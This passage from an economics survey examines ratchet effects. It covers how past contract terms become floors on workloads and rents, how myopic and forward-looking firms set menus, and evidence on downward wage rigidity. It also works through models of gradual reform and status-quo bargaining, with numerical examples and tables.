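Valenzuela-Stookey then asks how jobs change as machines improve and each period's menu sets the next period's ceilings. He calls a new menu more specialised than the old one if it meets two conditions:

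- A type that did none of a task under the old menu does none of it under the new one.
- A type that does both tasks under the new menu also did both under the old one.

The increase in specialisation is uniform if everyone who still does both tasks also keeps exactly the same amounts of each.

Under the paper's Proposition 6, if the firm is myopic, specialisation in every group increases or stays the same when machines improve. The result requires that, for any values of the two tasks, only one average mix of tasks is best for the firm to get from a group. If that's still true in the next period, the increase is uniform. The result doesn't require low heterogeneity.

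For example, suppose that in the group whose types range from 1 to 2, a better machine halves the value of A while B is still worth 1. The firm now gains 10x − 5 on each worker who swaps, and the best cut-off falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Workers between the two cut-offs give up their 10 units of A for 12.5 more units of B, so they now do 22.5 units of B. But workers already doing 25 units of B want the lighter job too, and the firm can't keep them from choosing it.

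The firm therefore loses 2.5 on half the workforce and gains 7.5 on a quarter of it. The average value per worker is 20.625, compared with 20 if the firm had left the jobs unchanged.

Suppose the value of A then recovers to 1. Valenzuela-Stookey doesn't consider this reversal, and his proposition covers only improvements in machines. But the step in his proof that limits how the cut-offs can move doesn't depend on which way the values change, so we can extend the calculation.

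The firm would like to go back to a cut-off of 1.5 and have the top half of the workforce do 25 units of B. But everyone above 1.25 now has a maximum workload of 22.5. The firm can't give a worker with a θ of 1.4 the old job of 10 units of each task either, because that would be a workload of 24.

The firm could try to bring back the workers with θ between 1.25 and 1.5 by offering a smaller mixed job. That job could combine 10 units of A with at most 7.5 units of B if a worker with a θ of 1.5 is to be no worse off. Everyone who still has 10 units of each task would also choose it. The firm would then get 17.5 units of work from people who now do 20 or 22.5, so it leaves the jobs as they are.

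| Situation | Types that do only B | Their units of B | Average workload | Average value per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original jobs | None | – | 25 | 20 |
| First menu, both tasks worth 1 | Above 1.5 | 25 | 23.75 | 22.5 |
| Value of A halves | Above 1.25 | 22.5 | 22.19 | 20.625 |
| Value of A recovers | Above 1.25 | 22.5 | 22.19 | 21.875 |

With the same task values as under the first menu, the firm now gets 21.875 per worker instead of 22.5. This loss of 0.625 per worker lasts as long as the values stay the same.

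In the running example, moderate falls in demand left the floors unchanged, but here a change in task values in either direction can lower the ceilings. Suppose machines then improve at B until a unit of A is worth 1.44 times as much as a unit of B. The firm would have workers with θ below 1.2 replace their 10 units of B with 8⅓ more units of A, while workers above 1.25 would go on doing only B. Only the 5% of workers between 1.2 and 1.25 would still do both tasks. Changes in task values therefore cause workers with both low and high θ to lose their mixed jobs, and these workers don't get those jobs back.

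A large enough change can break the first condition of Valenzuela-Stookey's definition. Suppose A became worth three times as much as B just after the first menu. The best cut-off for doing only A would then be about 1.73, so workers between 1.5 and 1.73 would switch from doing only B to doing only A. They would be as specialised as before but in the other task, which the condition doesn't allow. The proof covers how far each cut-off moves, but not the case where one passes the other's old position. The proposition therefore needs to exclude changes this large. The ratchet still works, because these workers don't return to a mixed job and their workloads don't rise.

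People also commonly specialise because they get better at what they do often, and the model leaves this out. Jobs that became narrower over the years would fit the model, but practice alone could also explain them. A better test would be whether workers resist going back to mixed jobs when the firm would benefit, and whether they do so because of the workload.

### Is it plausible that the firm doesn't look ahead?

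Valenzuela-Stookey calls myopia a strong assumption for a single firm and finds it easier to accept when firms compete for workers. He suggests that a single firm could still be myopic because of its managers' careers. A manager who wants good results soon will do the best they can within the existing constraints, and may not care how today's contracts will limit their successor.

The task example shows how this could happen. The manager who moves the cut-off to 1.25 while A is cheap raises the average value per worker by 0.625 in that period. If A then recovers, a successor loses 0.625 per worker in every later period, so the loss exceeds the gain if the recovery lasts more than one period. The first manager's results would look good, and the accounts wouldn't show that the firm had given up the right to assign heavier workloads.

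This explains why a manager might ignore the future, but not why the firm's owners would let them. Owners who understood the problem could require approval for permanent concessions or tie managers' pay to later profits. The defence is more convincing where nobody recognises a lighter workload as a lasting concession, which may be common because workloads don't appear on a payroll.

The assumption of fixed wages is harder to defend over many periods. Valenzuela-Stookey says that his model is better suited to the short run, or to markets where, for example, a collective agreement fixes wages. But a ratchet causes most of its harm over a long time, when the firm could renegotiate wages and pay workers to take on more work.

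Even then, the firm might not want to go back to the first menu. In the example, doing so would raise the average workload by about 1.56 units of B and produce an extra 0.625 of value per worker. A unit of B is worth 1 to the firm, but the firm would gain only if workers accepted, on average, less than 0.4 for each extra unit of workload. If they asked for more, the firm would leave them in the lighter jobs, even though it was free to pay them to give those jobs up.

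The law of motion may also be too strict. It sets next period's ceiling at whatever workload the last menu gave, however low. If machines did all of a group's work for one period, that group's workload would be zero, and the firm could never give it work again. Few workers could insist on keeping a workload of zero. A more realistic rule might protect workers' usual jobs but not a temporary lull, so the firm could cut workloads in a short slump without permanently lowering the ceiling.

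## How a forward-looking firm chooses differently

A myopic firm raises low-cost workers' rent until a further increase would no longer add to this year's profit. The last increase therefore earns the firm almost nothing this year, but it may be expensive next year if it becomes part of that year's floor, so a forward-looking firm stops raising rent earlier.

### Adding the cost of next year's floor

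As before, the firm must offer everyone the same menu each year, and for now it knows future demand. Let πₜ(u) be the most it can earn in year t if low-cost workers get a rent of u. Let Vₜ(R) be the most it can earn from year t onward if low-cost workers start that year with a floor of R, and let δ be the weight it puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. Then

Vₜ(R) = the largest value of πₜ(u) + δVₜ₊₁(u) over all rents u ≥ R.

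Economists call this a dynamic program. It breaks a plan for many years into one-year choices, which the firm can solve by working backward from the last year. The floor is all the firm needs to know about the past. If the higher floor will bind later, the second term falls as u rises. A myopic firm leaves that term out.

In the running example, the best rent for a single year is s − 3. Any other rent up to s − 2 costs the firm a quarter of the squared difference:

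πₜ(u) = πₜ(s − 3) − ¼(u − (s − 3))².

### A good year, then a bad one

Suppose demand is 5 this year and 4 next year, and then the job ends. Taken separately, the best rents for the two years are 2 and 1. The firm can't lower the rent in the second year and has no reason to raise it, so it pays the same rent in both. It picks the u that minimises

¼(u − 2)² + δ × ¼(u − 1)²,

which is the weighted average of 2 and 1:

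u = (2 + δ)/(1 + δ).

A myopic firm (δ = 0) pays 2, while a firm that cares equally about both years pays 1.5. The table compares their plans, with undiscounted totals.

| Plan | Year 1 menu (s = 5) | Year 2 menu (s = 4) | Low-cost worker's rent | Total profit | Profit plus expected rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floors | 4 units for 6, or 2 for 4 | 3 units for 4, or 1 for 2 | 2, then 1 | 7.5 | 9 |
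| Floors, myopic firm | 4 units for 6, or 2 for 4 | 3 units for 5, or 2 for 4 | 2, then 2 | 7.25 | 9.25 |
| Floors, forward-looking firm | 4 units for 5.5, or 1.5 for 3 | 3 units for 4.5, or 1.5 for 3 | 1.5, then 1.5 | 7.375 | 8.875 |

The first cuts in the rent cost the firm very little. For example, going from 2 to 1.9 loses the firm 0.0025 in the first year and saves it 0.0475 in the second.

To lower the rent, the firm asks high-cost workers for 1.5 units in the first year instead of 2. It now treats each of those units as costing 3.5, which is the 3 from the one-year problem plus 0.5 for the effect on next year's floor.

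Low-cost workers receive 0.5 less each year than they would from a myopic firm. Output is also lower in both years, because high-cost workers produce half a unit less than they would under a myopic firm.

Over the two years, low-cost workers get 3, the same as with no floor. The two totals are equal for any δ, because the present value of the rent is u(1 + δ) = 2 + δ, the same as a rent of 2 followed by a rent of 1. The right to keep past terms is worth 1 to a low-cost worker if the firm is myopic. If the firm looks ahead, the right makes the rent steadier but no larger, and the firm loses 0.125 because output is less efficient. The totals are exactly equal only because the firm's losses here are quadratic, but in any version a firm that expects the floor to bind will offer less in advance.

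### Longer plans

The same averaging works for any known sequence of demand, provided the rent never exceeds s − 2. The firm starts with the best rent for each year on its own. Wherever the rent would fall from one year to the next, the firm replaces both years' rents with their average, and it keeps merging years until the rent never falls.

For the earlier sequence of 5, 4, 6 and 5, the separate rents are 2, 1, 3 and 2. At δ = 1, the forward-looking firm pays rents of 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5. It earns 20.75, compared with 20.5 for the myopic firm and 21 with no floors. The average worker gains 4, compared with 5 under the myopic firm.

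A firm may look only a year or two ahead. Suppose demand falls from 6 to 5, stays there for a year, and then drops to 4. The floor then keeps the rent at whatever level the firm sets in the first year.

| Years the firm looks ahead | Low-cost worker's rent in every year | Total profit over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 19.75 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 20.31 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 20.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 20.5 |

Looking one year ahead gets the firm three-quarters of the possible gain. But *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes examples in which more foresight makes the principal worse off. Someone who looks only one period ahead may see the gain from departing from a plan in the next period, but not the punishment in the period after.

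In those examples, a principal does better if it commits to its announced plans. According to the survey, though, such commitments add nothing if pay can depend on past performance and the principal looks far enough ahead. The number of future periods it takes into account must be at least the number of past periods that affect current payoffs plus the number of periods it commits to, minus one. For example, if only the previous period affects current payoffs, a principal that looks two periods ahead gains nothing by fixing its plans for two periods.

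These models assume that the principal knows the agents' costs, so the condition doesn't carry over directly to hidden types. But in the running example, a forward-looking firm also gains nothing by promising to follow its plan, because it will still want to do so in the second year. The firm would benefit from a way to remove the floor.

The survey also considers agents who look further ahead than the principal. They may depart from a plan early on to change what the principal asks of them later. A union dealing with a myopic employer would have a similar reason to press for gains in good years.

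### When foresight changes nothing

If demand never falls, the forward-looking firm and the myopic firm offer the same menus. Suppose every type gains at least as much from each year's most profitable menu without floors as from the previous year's. Offering these menus then satisfies every floor and earns the firm the most it could earn each year without floors. No other plan can do better, however much weight the firm puts on the future.

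This proof works for any number of types. The firm needs to know only that its desired rents won't fall, not what demand will be.

If demand might fall, the firm offers a lower rent in the first year, and the greater the risk, the lower the rent. If demand is 5 now and next year will be 4 with probability p and 5 otherwise, the best first-year rent is (2 + δp)/(1 + δp), or about 1.67 if δ = 1 and p is one half. If demand holds up, the firm raises the rent to 2. It has a reason to wait because it can raise a rent later but can't lower it.

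If demand is equally likely to be 5 or 4 in every year, forever, the firm pays 1 until the first good year and 2 − δ/2 from that year on, which is 1.55 at δ = 0.9. The rent then stays the same whatever happens to demand.

Foresight matters more when demand swings widely. When demand alternates between 9 and 5, the myopic firm owes every worker 1 more after each cycle. Its profit is 27.5 in the first cycle and falls by 2 in each later one. A firm that gives all years equal weight sets the low-cost worker's rent at 4.5 in the first boom and keeps it there. At that level, it never has to pay high-cost workers to stay with their own contract in a slump, so its obligations stop growing and it earns 28.375 in every cycle.

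### Many types

Valenzuela-Stookey doesn't solve the forward-looking case, and none of the other works discussed here gives a general solution when workers have private types. The problem is difficult because the firm has to track a separate floor for each type, and today's menu changes every floor at once.

Some cases are still manageable. Suppose workers' unit costs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, demand is 5 in the first year and 4 in the second, and both years count equally. Without floors, a worker with unit cost c would make 6 − 2c units in the first year and 5 − 2c in the second.

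The most efficient worker's rent is the sum of all the types' outputs. Suppose the firm had to respect only this worker's floor. An extra unit from any type would then have the same effect on that floor, so the firm would change everyone's output by the same amount. It would ask for half a unit less in the first year and half a unit more in the second, making output 5.5 − 2c in both years. Each worker's output and pay would then be the same in both years, so the plan would satisfy all the other floors too.

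The firm therefore offers the same menu for two years, even though demand has fallen. With two types, the low-cost type's output still fell with demand, from 4 units to 3, because it didn't affect anyone's rent. But with many types, every worker's output affects the rent of someone slightly more efficient. A myopic firm would also keep its first menu in the second year, but that menu is more generous, and the firm would lose 0.5 compared with having no floors, while the forward-looking firm loses 0.25.

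### A temporary change in task values

The task-swap example works the same way. After the first menu, workers whose type is above 1.5 do 25 units of B, and everyone else does 10 units of each task. Suppose a better machine then halves the value of A for one period, and the firm knows that A will recover in the next. If it moves the cut-off to x, the average value per worker is

- 5 + 25x − 10x² while A is worth half as much, and
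- 30x − 10x² after it recovers.

The first is largest at x = 1.25 and the second at x = 1.5. A firm that gives both periods equal weight chooses 1.375 and gets a total of 42.8125 per worker. A myopic firm that moves to 1.25 gets 42.5, as does a firm that leaves the cut-off at 1.5 throughout. If the firm gives the second period a weight of δ, the best cut-off is (1.25 + 1.5δ)/(1 + δ).

Under the forward-looking firm, one worker in eight loses a mixed job, instead of one in four under the myopic firm. Workers who do only B do 23.75 units of it instead of 22.5. The longer the firm expects A to stay valuable after it recovers, the less the firm changes. If it expects the recovery to last four periods, it moves the cut-off only to 1.45.

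### Employers who hold back raises

Economists have found a similar pattern in wage models without private types. In Elsby (2006), *Evaluating the Economic Significance of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, workers' productivity rises with their wage, but a pay cut lowers productivity more than a raise of the same size increases it. Last year's wage is therefore a soft floor, which the firm can go below only by losing productivity.

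Suppose a cut does 25% more harm than a raise does good, and the wage is now 100. If business worsens and the firm would ideally pay 90, a myopic firm keeps the wage at 100. If the ideal wage falls to 70, it cuts pay, but only to 87.5. If the ideal wage rises to 110, it raises pay to 110. A forward-looking firm would raise pay by less, because a higher wage now makes a harmful cut more likely later.

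Elsby also explains why even myopic firms give smaller raises. A firm that didn't cut pay in the last slump doesn't need to raise it as much in the next boom. Without floors, the rent in the four-year example would rise from 1 to 3 in the third year, but a myopic firm bound by floors raises it only from 2 to 3. In Elsby's model, the smaller raises fully offset the missing cuts in the long run, so resistance to wage cuts has no effect on average wage growth.

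Elsby tests this using changes in inflation. When prices rise quickly, a firm can reduce real pay without cutting the number on the payslip, so the floor matters less. In the running example, 5% inflation would lower the low-cost worker's floor from 2 to about 1.8 by eroding the value of last year's pay. Firms should therefore give larger real raises when inflation is high.

Data from the United States and Britain between the 1970s and about 2000 fit this prediction. Elsby compares inflation rates of 1% and 20%. At the lower rate, the lack of pay cuts adds 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points to average real wage growth, while smaller raises subtract 0.71 to 1.37 points. The net effect is at most 0.15 points. Elsby estimates that even with zero inflation, wage rigidity would reduce employment by no more than about 0.25 percentage points.

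Employers have also given this reason. Elsby quotes the economist Truman Bewley, who reported that some business leaders were holding back raises because they knew they would "not be able to reverse the increases during the next downturn".

Stüber and Beissinger (2010), in *Does Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity Dampen Wage Increases?*, repeated the test on 169 million changes in earnings in West Germany between 1975 and 2007. They included only men who stayed in the same job, whereas Elsby had included people who changed jobs. More workers move to better-paid jobs in booms, when inflation also tends to be high, and these moves could produce larger raises at high inflation even if no firm were holding back raises.

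Using regional data and a method close to Elsby's, Stüber and Beissinger found that raises at the 80th and 90th percentiles were smaller when inflation was low. With data on individuals, they found this effect only at the 90th percentile, where real raises were about 0.07 percentage points larger for each extra point of consumer price inflation. This suggests that German firms held back only their largest raises, and by a small amount.

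It's also unclear how hard it is for firms to cut nominal wages. Elsby and Solon (2019), in *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, review studies based on payroll records and payslips, which are more accurate than survey answers. They conclude that, except in extreme circumstances such as a legal ban on cuts, these studies contradict the old assumption that employers can't cut nominal wages. But payroll data often combine basic pay with overtime and commission, which can fall even if the basic wage doesn't. Fallick, Villar and Wascher (2020), in *Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity in the United States*, use data on individual jobs and still find significant rigidity during and after the Great Recession. If firms can cut pay more easily than Elsby's model assumes, they have less reason to hold back raises.

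None of this directly tests the ratchet on rents. The firm in Elsby's model knows its workers' productivity and only restrains pay, whereas a firm that cannot observe its workers' types must also distort output.

### When past pay makes workers richer

Past pay can raise what workers demand even if they have no right to keep their old terms. In *High Compensation Creates a Ratchet Effect* (Gersbach and Glazer, 2003), a worker who earned well last year is wealthier this year. That wealth leaves them better off than they would otherwise be if they refuse the job, and they need more money to give up the same amount of free time. The firm knows all of this, so nobody has private information.

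For example, suppose a worker's utility is the square root of the product of wealth and free time. A worker with wealth 1 would need to be paid 1 to give up half their free time, while a worker with wealth 8 would need to be paid 8.

The table applies Gersbach and Glazer's formulas to a worker who starts with wealth of 1 and whose full-time output is worth 64 a year. The worker isn't sure of being rehired, so each year's offer has to be acceptable on its own.

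| Plan | Year 1 | Wealth entering year 2 | Year 2 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same worker, myopic firm | 88% of the time for 7 | 8 | 65% of the time for 14.6 | 75.7 |
| Same worker, forward-looking firm | 75% of the time for 3 | 4 | 75% of the time for 12 | 81 |
| New worker in year 2 | 88% of the time for 7 | 1 | 88% of the time for 7 | 98 |

The forward-looking firm asks for less work in the first year so that the worker doesn't become too rich. It also has to cap first-year earnings. Without a cap, the worker would work more than the firm wants, because a richer worker gets a better deal the next year.

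But the firm does best by hiring someone new. It would keep the first worker only if a year's experience raised their output by about a third or more. In their published version, Gersbach and Glazer (2009) describe a worker who can't borrow, and conclude that the ratchet effect can make wages rise over time and lead firms to fire older workers.

The firm is less certain to show this early restraint if the worker expects to be rehired. Such a worker may accept less in the first year because higher pay now also means higher pay later. Gersbach and Glazer show that the firm may ask for either more or less first-year work than it would if it were hiring for only one year.

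### Keeping a rent out of the floor

If the floor comes from past terms, the firm can try to write those terms so that some of the rent doesn't carry over. In the two-year example, this could raise profit to 7.5, the amount the firm would earn without floors. The gain would be 0.25 for a myopic firm but only 0.125 for a forward-looking one, which has already reduced its loss from the floor by offering less.

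One way is to pay part of the rent as a one-off bonus. If workers can insist on any contract from the old menu, the firm has to take the bonus out of the regular pay in both contracts. It could offer 4 units for 5 or 2 units for 3, and pay everyone a bonus of 1. Next year, the old menu without the bonus is worth 1 to low-cost workers and nothing to high-cost workers, who would rather quit than accept it. If the firm instead left the high-cost contract at 2 units for 4, low-cost workers could choose it next year and keep a rent of 2.

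This costs the firm no more in the first year than its usual menu. Low-cost workers get 2 and then 1, the same total a forward-looking firm would otherwise give them, so they have little reason to object unless they value a steady income. They should object if the firm is myopic, because they would lose 1.

Keeping the bonus separate is harder. If the firm pays it in every good year, workers may come to treat it as part of their normal terms. And if the floor comes from wealth, as in Gersbach and Glazer's model, calling the payment a bonus makes no difference, because it adds to the worker's wealth either way.

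There is some evidence that firms use more flexible kinds of pay in this way. Lebow, Saks and Wilson (1999) examined US data on the cost of wages and benefits and found that total compensation was modestly less rigid than wages alone. Firms appeared to avoid some, but not all, of the rigidity by varying benefits.

An expiry date goes further, because all the terms lapse at the end of the year. This also gives the firm 7.5 if it still makes everyone the same offer. If it can tailor its second-year offers to what each worker chose in the first, the expiry date brings back the ratchet on targets. A low-cost worker who posed as high-cost would get 2 in the first year and another 2 in the second, when the firm would ask high-cost workers for 2 units. To make low-cost workers reveal themselves, the firm would have to pay them 8 for 4 units in the first year. Its total profit would be 7.25, less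 than the 7.375 it earns with a floor and a common menu. A firm that can't promise to ignore what it learns may therefore be better off leaving the protection in place.

For tasks, an expiry date would mean a temporary assignment. In the swap example, the firm could use a cut-off of 1.25 while A was less valuable and then return to 1.5, for a total of 43.125 instead of 42.8125. Workers would have to accept the heavier workload again, which may be difficult if the floor reflects what they are used to rather than what their contract says.

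The firm could also let the guarantee rise and fall with demand, but a court would then need to be able to check demand. If only the firm can see it, the firm could falsely claim a bad year to cut workers' rent, which is the problem in Dewatripont's labor contracts.

Finally, the firm can protect only its current workers and offer new hires a separate menu, so its obligation shrinks as staff leave. If half the workforce leaves between the two years, the second-year floor applies to half as many workers, and at δ = 1 the best first-year rent rises from 1.5 to about 1.67. In Elsby's model, firms also lower new hires' starting pay to make up for wages they can't easily cut later.

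But with separate menus, the firm pays people differently for the same work and has a reason to dismiss the workers it has protected. In the bad year, workers with a floor of 2 earn the firm 2.25 per person, while similar new hires would earn it 2.5. The firm would replace the protected workers unless dismissing them costs more than 0.25 per person, so the guarantee is worth little without some protection against dismissal.

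## Reforms that need consent when each reform is the next default

In the running example, only the firm looks ahead. Workers pick the best contract on this year's menu, because no single worker's choice affects later offers. But a government that wants to restructure an industry may need the workforce to approve each step, and a party that wants to change a law may need a rival's support. Each agreement becomes the default in the next round, so those whose consent is needed may refuse an offer that is good now, or accept one that is bad now, because of what would follow.

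### Paying workers to leave in stages

*Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1992) studies governments moving from central planning to a market economy. An efficient industry would employ fewer people and require more work from each. The government wants to reach that outcome while conceding as little rent as possible, but the workers differ. A companion paper, *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1991), assumes that each worker privately knows how good their opportunities are outside the industry.

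Suppose every worker who leaves a state factory saves the government 2.5 a year. Half the workers have good prospects and would lose 1 a year by leaving, and the other half would lose 2. Everyone has the right to keep their job. If there were only one year, the government would offer 1 to anyone who left, and half the workers would accept. Its average gain would be 0.75 per worker, compared with 0.5 if it paid everyone 2 to leave.

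With two years and no discounting, the government has three main options.

| Plan | Payment for leaving in year 1 | Payment for leaving in year 2 | Rent of a worker with good prospects | Government's gain per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves at once | 4 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Workers leave in stages | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Half leave, and no second offer | 2 | None | 0 | 1.5 |

The government would like to promise that it will never make a second offer. But once the workers with good prospects have left, it can gain another 0.5 on each remaining worker by offering them 2. Workers with good prospects expect this and could earn a rent of 1 by waiting, so the government has to pay them 3 to leave in the first year. The landlord in Hart and Tirole's model has the same problem when tenants wait for a cheaper lease.

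Reforming in stages is still cheaper than buying everyone out immediately. A worker with good prospects who holds out for the higher payment gets it for one year instead of two, so the government can concede half as much rent. The drawback is that workers with poor prospects stay an extra year in jobs the government would pay them to leave.

Dewatripont and Roland find that gradual reform is best for a government that can't commit, if exit payments are so high that it would prefer partial reform to full reform. Otherwise, faster reform may be better. If each departure in the example saved 4 a year, the government would gain 4 per worker by buying everyone out at once, but only 3.5 by buying them out in stages.

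### Using the next vote to win this one

When the government needs only a majority, it can also play groups of workers off against each other. Suppose groups A, B and C each have job protections worth 4 a year, and any change needs the votes of two groups. A group votes for any proposal that costs it nothing. In the second and last year, the government will use two groups' votes to abolish the protections of the third, choosing the group with the most valuable protections. It breaks ties by picking A before B and B before C.

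If this year's vote fails, A will get 4 this year and nothing next year. The government can therefore propose to cut A's protections to 2 and leave the others at 4. A would then get 2 in each year, the same total as if the vote fails, so it votes yes. C also votes yes, since it will keep its protections either way. Next year A and C vote to abolish B's protections.

A and B each end up with 4 over the two years. They would each have had 8 if they had blocked every change, and together they had the votes to do so. But A can't count on B's support, because B would lose nothing by voting against A next year.

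Dewatripont and Roland show that a government can win majority approval for a plan that hurts the majority over time. A group that expects to be in the minority tomorrow makes concessions today, and the government then uses that group's votes against another group. They conclude that democracy may be less of an obstacle to efficient reform than it seems, although in their example the government's success comes entirely at the workers' expense.

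The threat has to be credible. If A thought the government had only an even chance of controlling next year's agenda, it would expect 6 from voting no and would demand 3 a year. A government that is likely to lose office therefore has to offer more, even if its current majority is large.

Wei (1997), in *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, also finds that gradual reform can split the opposition, so a beneficial reform can pass in stages even if a majority would have blocked it as a whole. But Wei finds that if voters would accept either approach, doing everything at once often wins more support and is more efficient.

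Stopping a reform halfway can also create new opponents. Hellman argues in *Winners Take All* that reform in postcommunist countries met more serious resistance from groups profiting from half-reformed economies than from striking workers and other early losers. Those groups were defending gains from an earlier reform, much as workers defend a rent that has become their floor.

### Proposers who hold back

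In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) ask how much reform a politician should propose when someone else may hold power next. In each of two periods, a proposer suggests a policy and a veto player accepts it or keeps the status quo. The first period's policy becomes the second period's status quo, and an election in between may replace either person.

For example, suppose policy is a point on a line, with the status quo at 0. A radical proposer wants policy at 5 and a reactionary wants it at −3. The veto player in the first period is a moderate who wants 1, but in the second period it could be a progressive who wants 2 or a conservative who wants 0. Everyone's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and what they want. The second period counts three times as much as the first, perhaps because the policy set in that period stays in place for longer.

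Suppose for now that the moderate considers only the current period. She'll accept anything up to 2, which is as far from her ideal as 0 is. A myopic radical therefore proposes 2 and a myopic reactionary proposes no change. If the proposers look ahead, their proposals depend on who will hold power next.

| Next proposer and veto player | What becomes of a first-period policy x | Radical proposes now | Reactionary proposes now |
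|---|---|---|---|
| Radical and progressive | Moves to 4 − x | 0.5 | 2 |
| Reactionary and conservative | Moves to −x | 0 | 1.5 |
| Radical and conservative | Stays at x | 2 | 0 |
| Reactionary and progressive | Stays at x | 2 | 0 |

If the next veto player is a progressive, the radical gains by leaving her dissatisfied. At a status quo of 0, the progressive would accept a policy of 4, but at a status quo of 2 she already has what she wants and would accept no further change. The radical therefore proposes only 0.5 now and gets 3.5 later. The radical's total loss is (9/2)² + 3(3/2)² = 27, compared with 36 if she takes 2 now and policy stays there.

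A reactionary who expects the same successors concedes 2 now, which satisfies the progressive and prevents a move to 4. He proposes four times as much reform as the radical.

The radical also holds back if she expects a reactionary to take over and work with a conservative. Each step she moves the policy away from 0 makes the conservative more willing to accept an equal step in the other direction. But if the next proposer and veto player will disagree, neither will be able to change the policy, so the radical moves it as far as she can now.

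Real proposers don't know who will win. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that proposers put more weight on avoiding a hostile pair than on exploiting a friendly one, because losses grow faster as policy moves further away. Suppose a progressive veto player becomes more likely and a conservative less likely. With the positions in this example, the radical offers less reform now and waits for the better moment only if she has more than a 62.5% chance of keeping the power to propose. Otherwise she offers more, because the lower risk of a hostile pair outweighs the better chance of a friendly one.

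They illustrate their results with Britain's House of Lords. In 1958 a Conservative government let people without hereditary titles join the chamber, and Labour opposed the change. A Conservative politician later argued that such reforms had protected the Lords from abolition. In 1969 left-wing Labour members helped defeat their own government's attempt to weaken the chamber because they feared that a reformed Lords would last longer. These cases show that politicians reason this way, but not how often such reasoning decides a vote.

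The model also predicts that proposers will make their boldest proposals early in a term, when the next chance to revise them is far away. Members of the US Congress introduced 35% of bills in the first four months of each two-year session between 1974 and 2013. This is weak support, since anyone who wants a bill to pass has reason to start early.

### Foresight can hurt the person giving consent

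Suppose the moderate looks ahead too, and knows that a radical and a progressive will hold power next. If she rejects every offer, policy will stay at 0 for now and then move to 4, giving her a loss of 1 + 3 × 9 = 28. She would rather have any permanent policy up to about 3.65. A policy above 2 will be permanent, because the progressive wouldn't let the radical move it higher.

The radical can therefore propose 3.65 immediately, and the moderate will accept. If the moderate were known to be shortsighted, the radical would propose 0.5 now and 3.5 later, and the moderate would lose only 19. Looking ahead makes the moderate worse off because she can't commit to rejecting extreme proposals.

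Foresight can also help both sides. If a reactionary and a conservative are likely to take over, a radical and a moderate may agree to move policy slightly *toward* the reactionary. The conservative will then be less dissatisfied and will accept only a smaller swing. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016) point out in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, an earlier draft, that the radical and the moderate both gain from this. They compare it with Gerhard Schröder's defense of his welfare and labor reforms in Germany. Schröder argued that if his government didn't modernize the country, unchecked market forces would.

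### Turning down an improvement

A player may even reject a proposal that would make both sides better off. Acharya and Ortner (2017), in *Policy Reform*, show why with a model in which two players start with nothing and can share a total of at most 1. In each period, the players receive a random proposal that gives neither of them less than they have now. If both approve it, it becomes the new status quo, and they keep looking for improvements. The proposals are random to reflect how hard it is to find good compromises.

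Let Wᵢ be what player i expects to get when the whole 1 is still available. A player who already has zᵢ keeps it and bargains over what remains, so their expected total is

zᵢ + (1 − z₁ − z₂)Wᵢ.

Approving a proposal raises the first term by the player's own gain. But it also leaves less to bargain over, which lowers the second term by Wᵢ for each unit that the two players gain in total. Since that bargaining starts only next period, the player discounts it by δ and approves the proposal only if

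own gain ≥ δWᵢ × total gain.

Suppose every possible improvement is equally likely, δ is 0.9 and the players have many periods left. Wᵢ is then about 0.37, and each player insists on at least a third of any gain. If the first proposal gives player 1 a payoff of 0.5 and player 2 0.2, player 2 rejects it, because waiting is worth 0.33 to player 2 and accepting is worth only 0.3, including the claim on the 0.3 still undivided.

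On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the proposals that both players accept form a cone whose point is the status quo. In this example, two-thirds of mutually beneficial proposals lie outside the cone. The players lose about a quarter of the possible value because they wait so long for a balanced proposal.

Player 2 would accept the 0.2 if player 1 could promise to favor player 2 in later rounds. But once player 1 has 0.5, player 1 will insist on a third of every later gain as well.

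Early agreements therefore have lasting effects. At the start, player 1 could end up with anything from a third to two-thirds of the total. If the players first agree on 0.4 for player 1 and 0.2 for player 2, player 1 will end up with between 0.53 and 0.67. Some proposals that both players would have accepted at the start are now unacceptable, even though they would still benefit both.

More patient players are pickier. At δ = 0.99, each insists on about 44% of any gain, and they reject 88% of proposals. But they lose less by waiting, so together they get 0.89 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.74 before. As they become extremely patient, the cone narrows to a line and the loss disappears.

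### Why a worse policy can be easier to agree on

In Acharya and Ortner's model, the players' circumstances never change, but Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, consider parties whose preferences change over time. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2018), in *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments*, report the earlier paper's finding that parties may keep a policy they both dislike because each fears it won't be able to undo a change later. Their own model adds a second way to intervene that is always worse for everyone than the first, and they find that the parties may choose it.

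Suppose two parties must both agree before the government can support an industry in crisis, or withdraw the support later. One party is keen on intervention and the other is reluctant. The table shows how much each party gains in a year with intervention compared with a year without it.

| Policy | Keen party, crisis | Reluctant party, crisis | Keen party, normal times | Reluctant party, normal times |
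|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient support | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Inefficient support | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

There is a crisis this year and an even chance that it will continue next year, which is the last. The reluctant party makes next year's proposal. Both parties would gain from efficient support this year, and the reluctant party would gain 1 from it in each year of crisis. But if they agree to support now and the crisis ends, the keen party will veto repeal of the support, and the reluctant party will lose 3 next year. Agreeing now therefore gives the reluctant party an expected total of 1 + ½ − 1½ = 0 over the two years. It refuses because it can expect 0.5 by waiting and agreeing only if the crisis continues.

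The reluctant party will accept inefficient support, however, because the keen party will also want to repeal it if the crisis ends. If the crisis continues, both parties will agree to replace it with the efficient version. The reluctant party expects 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 if they wait, and the keen party expects 2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9, compared with 1.5. Having the inefficient policy available therefore makes both parties better off.

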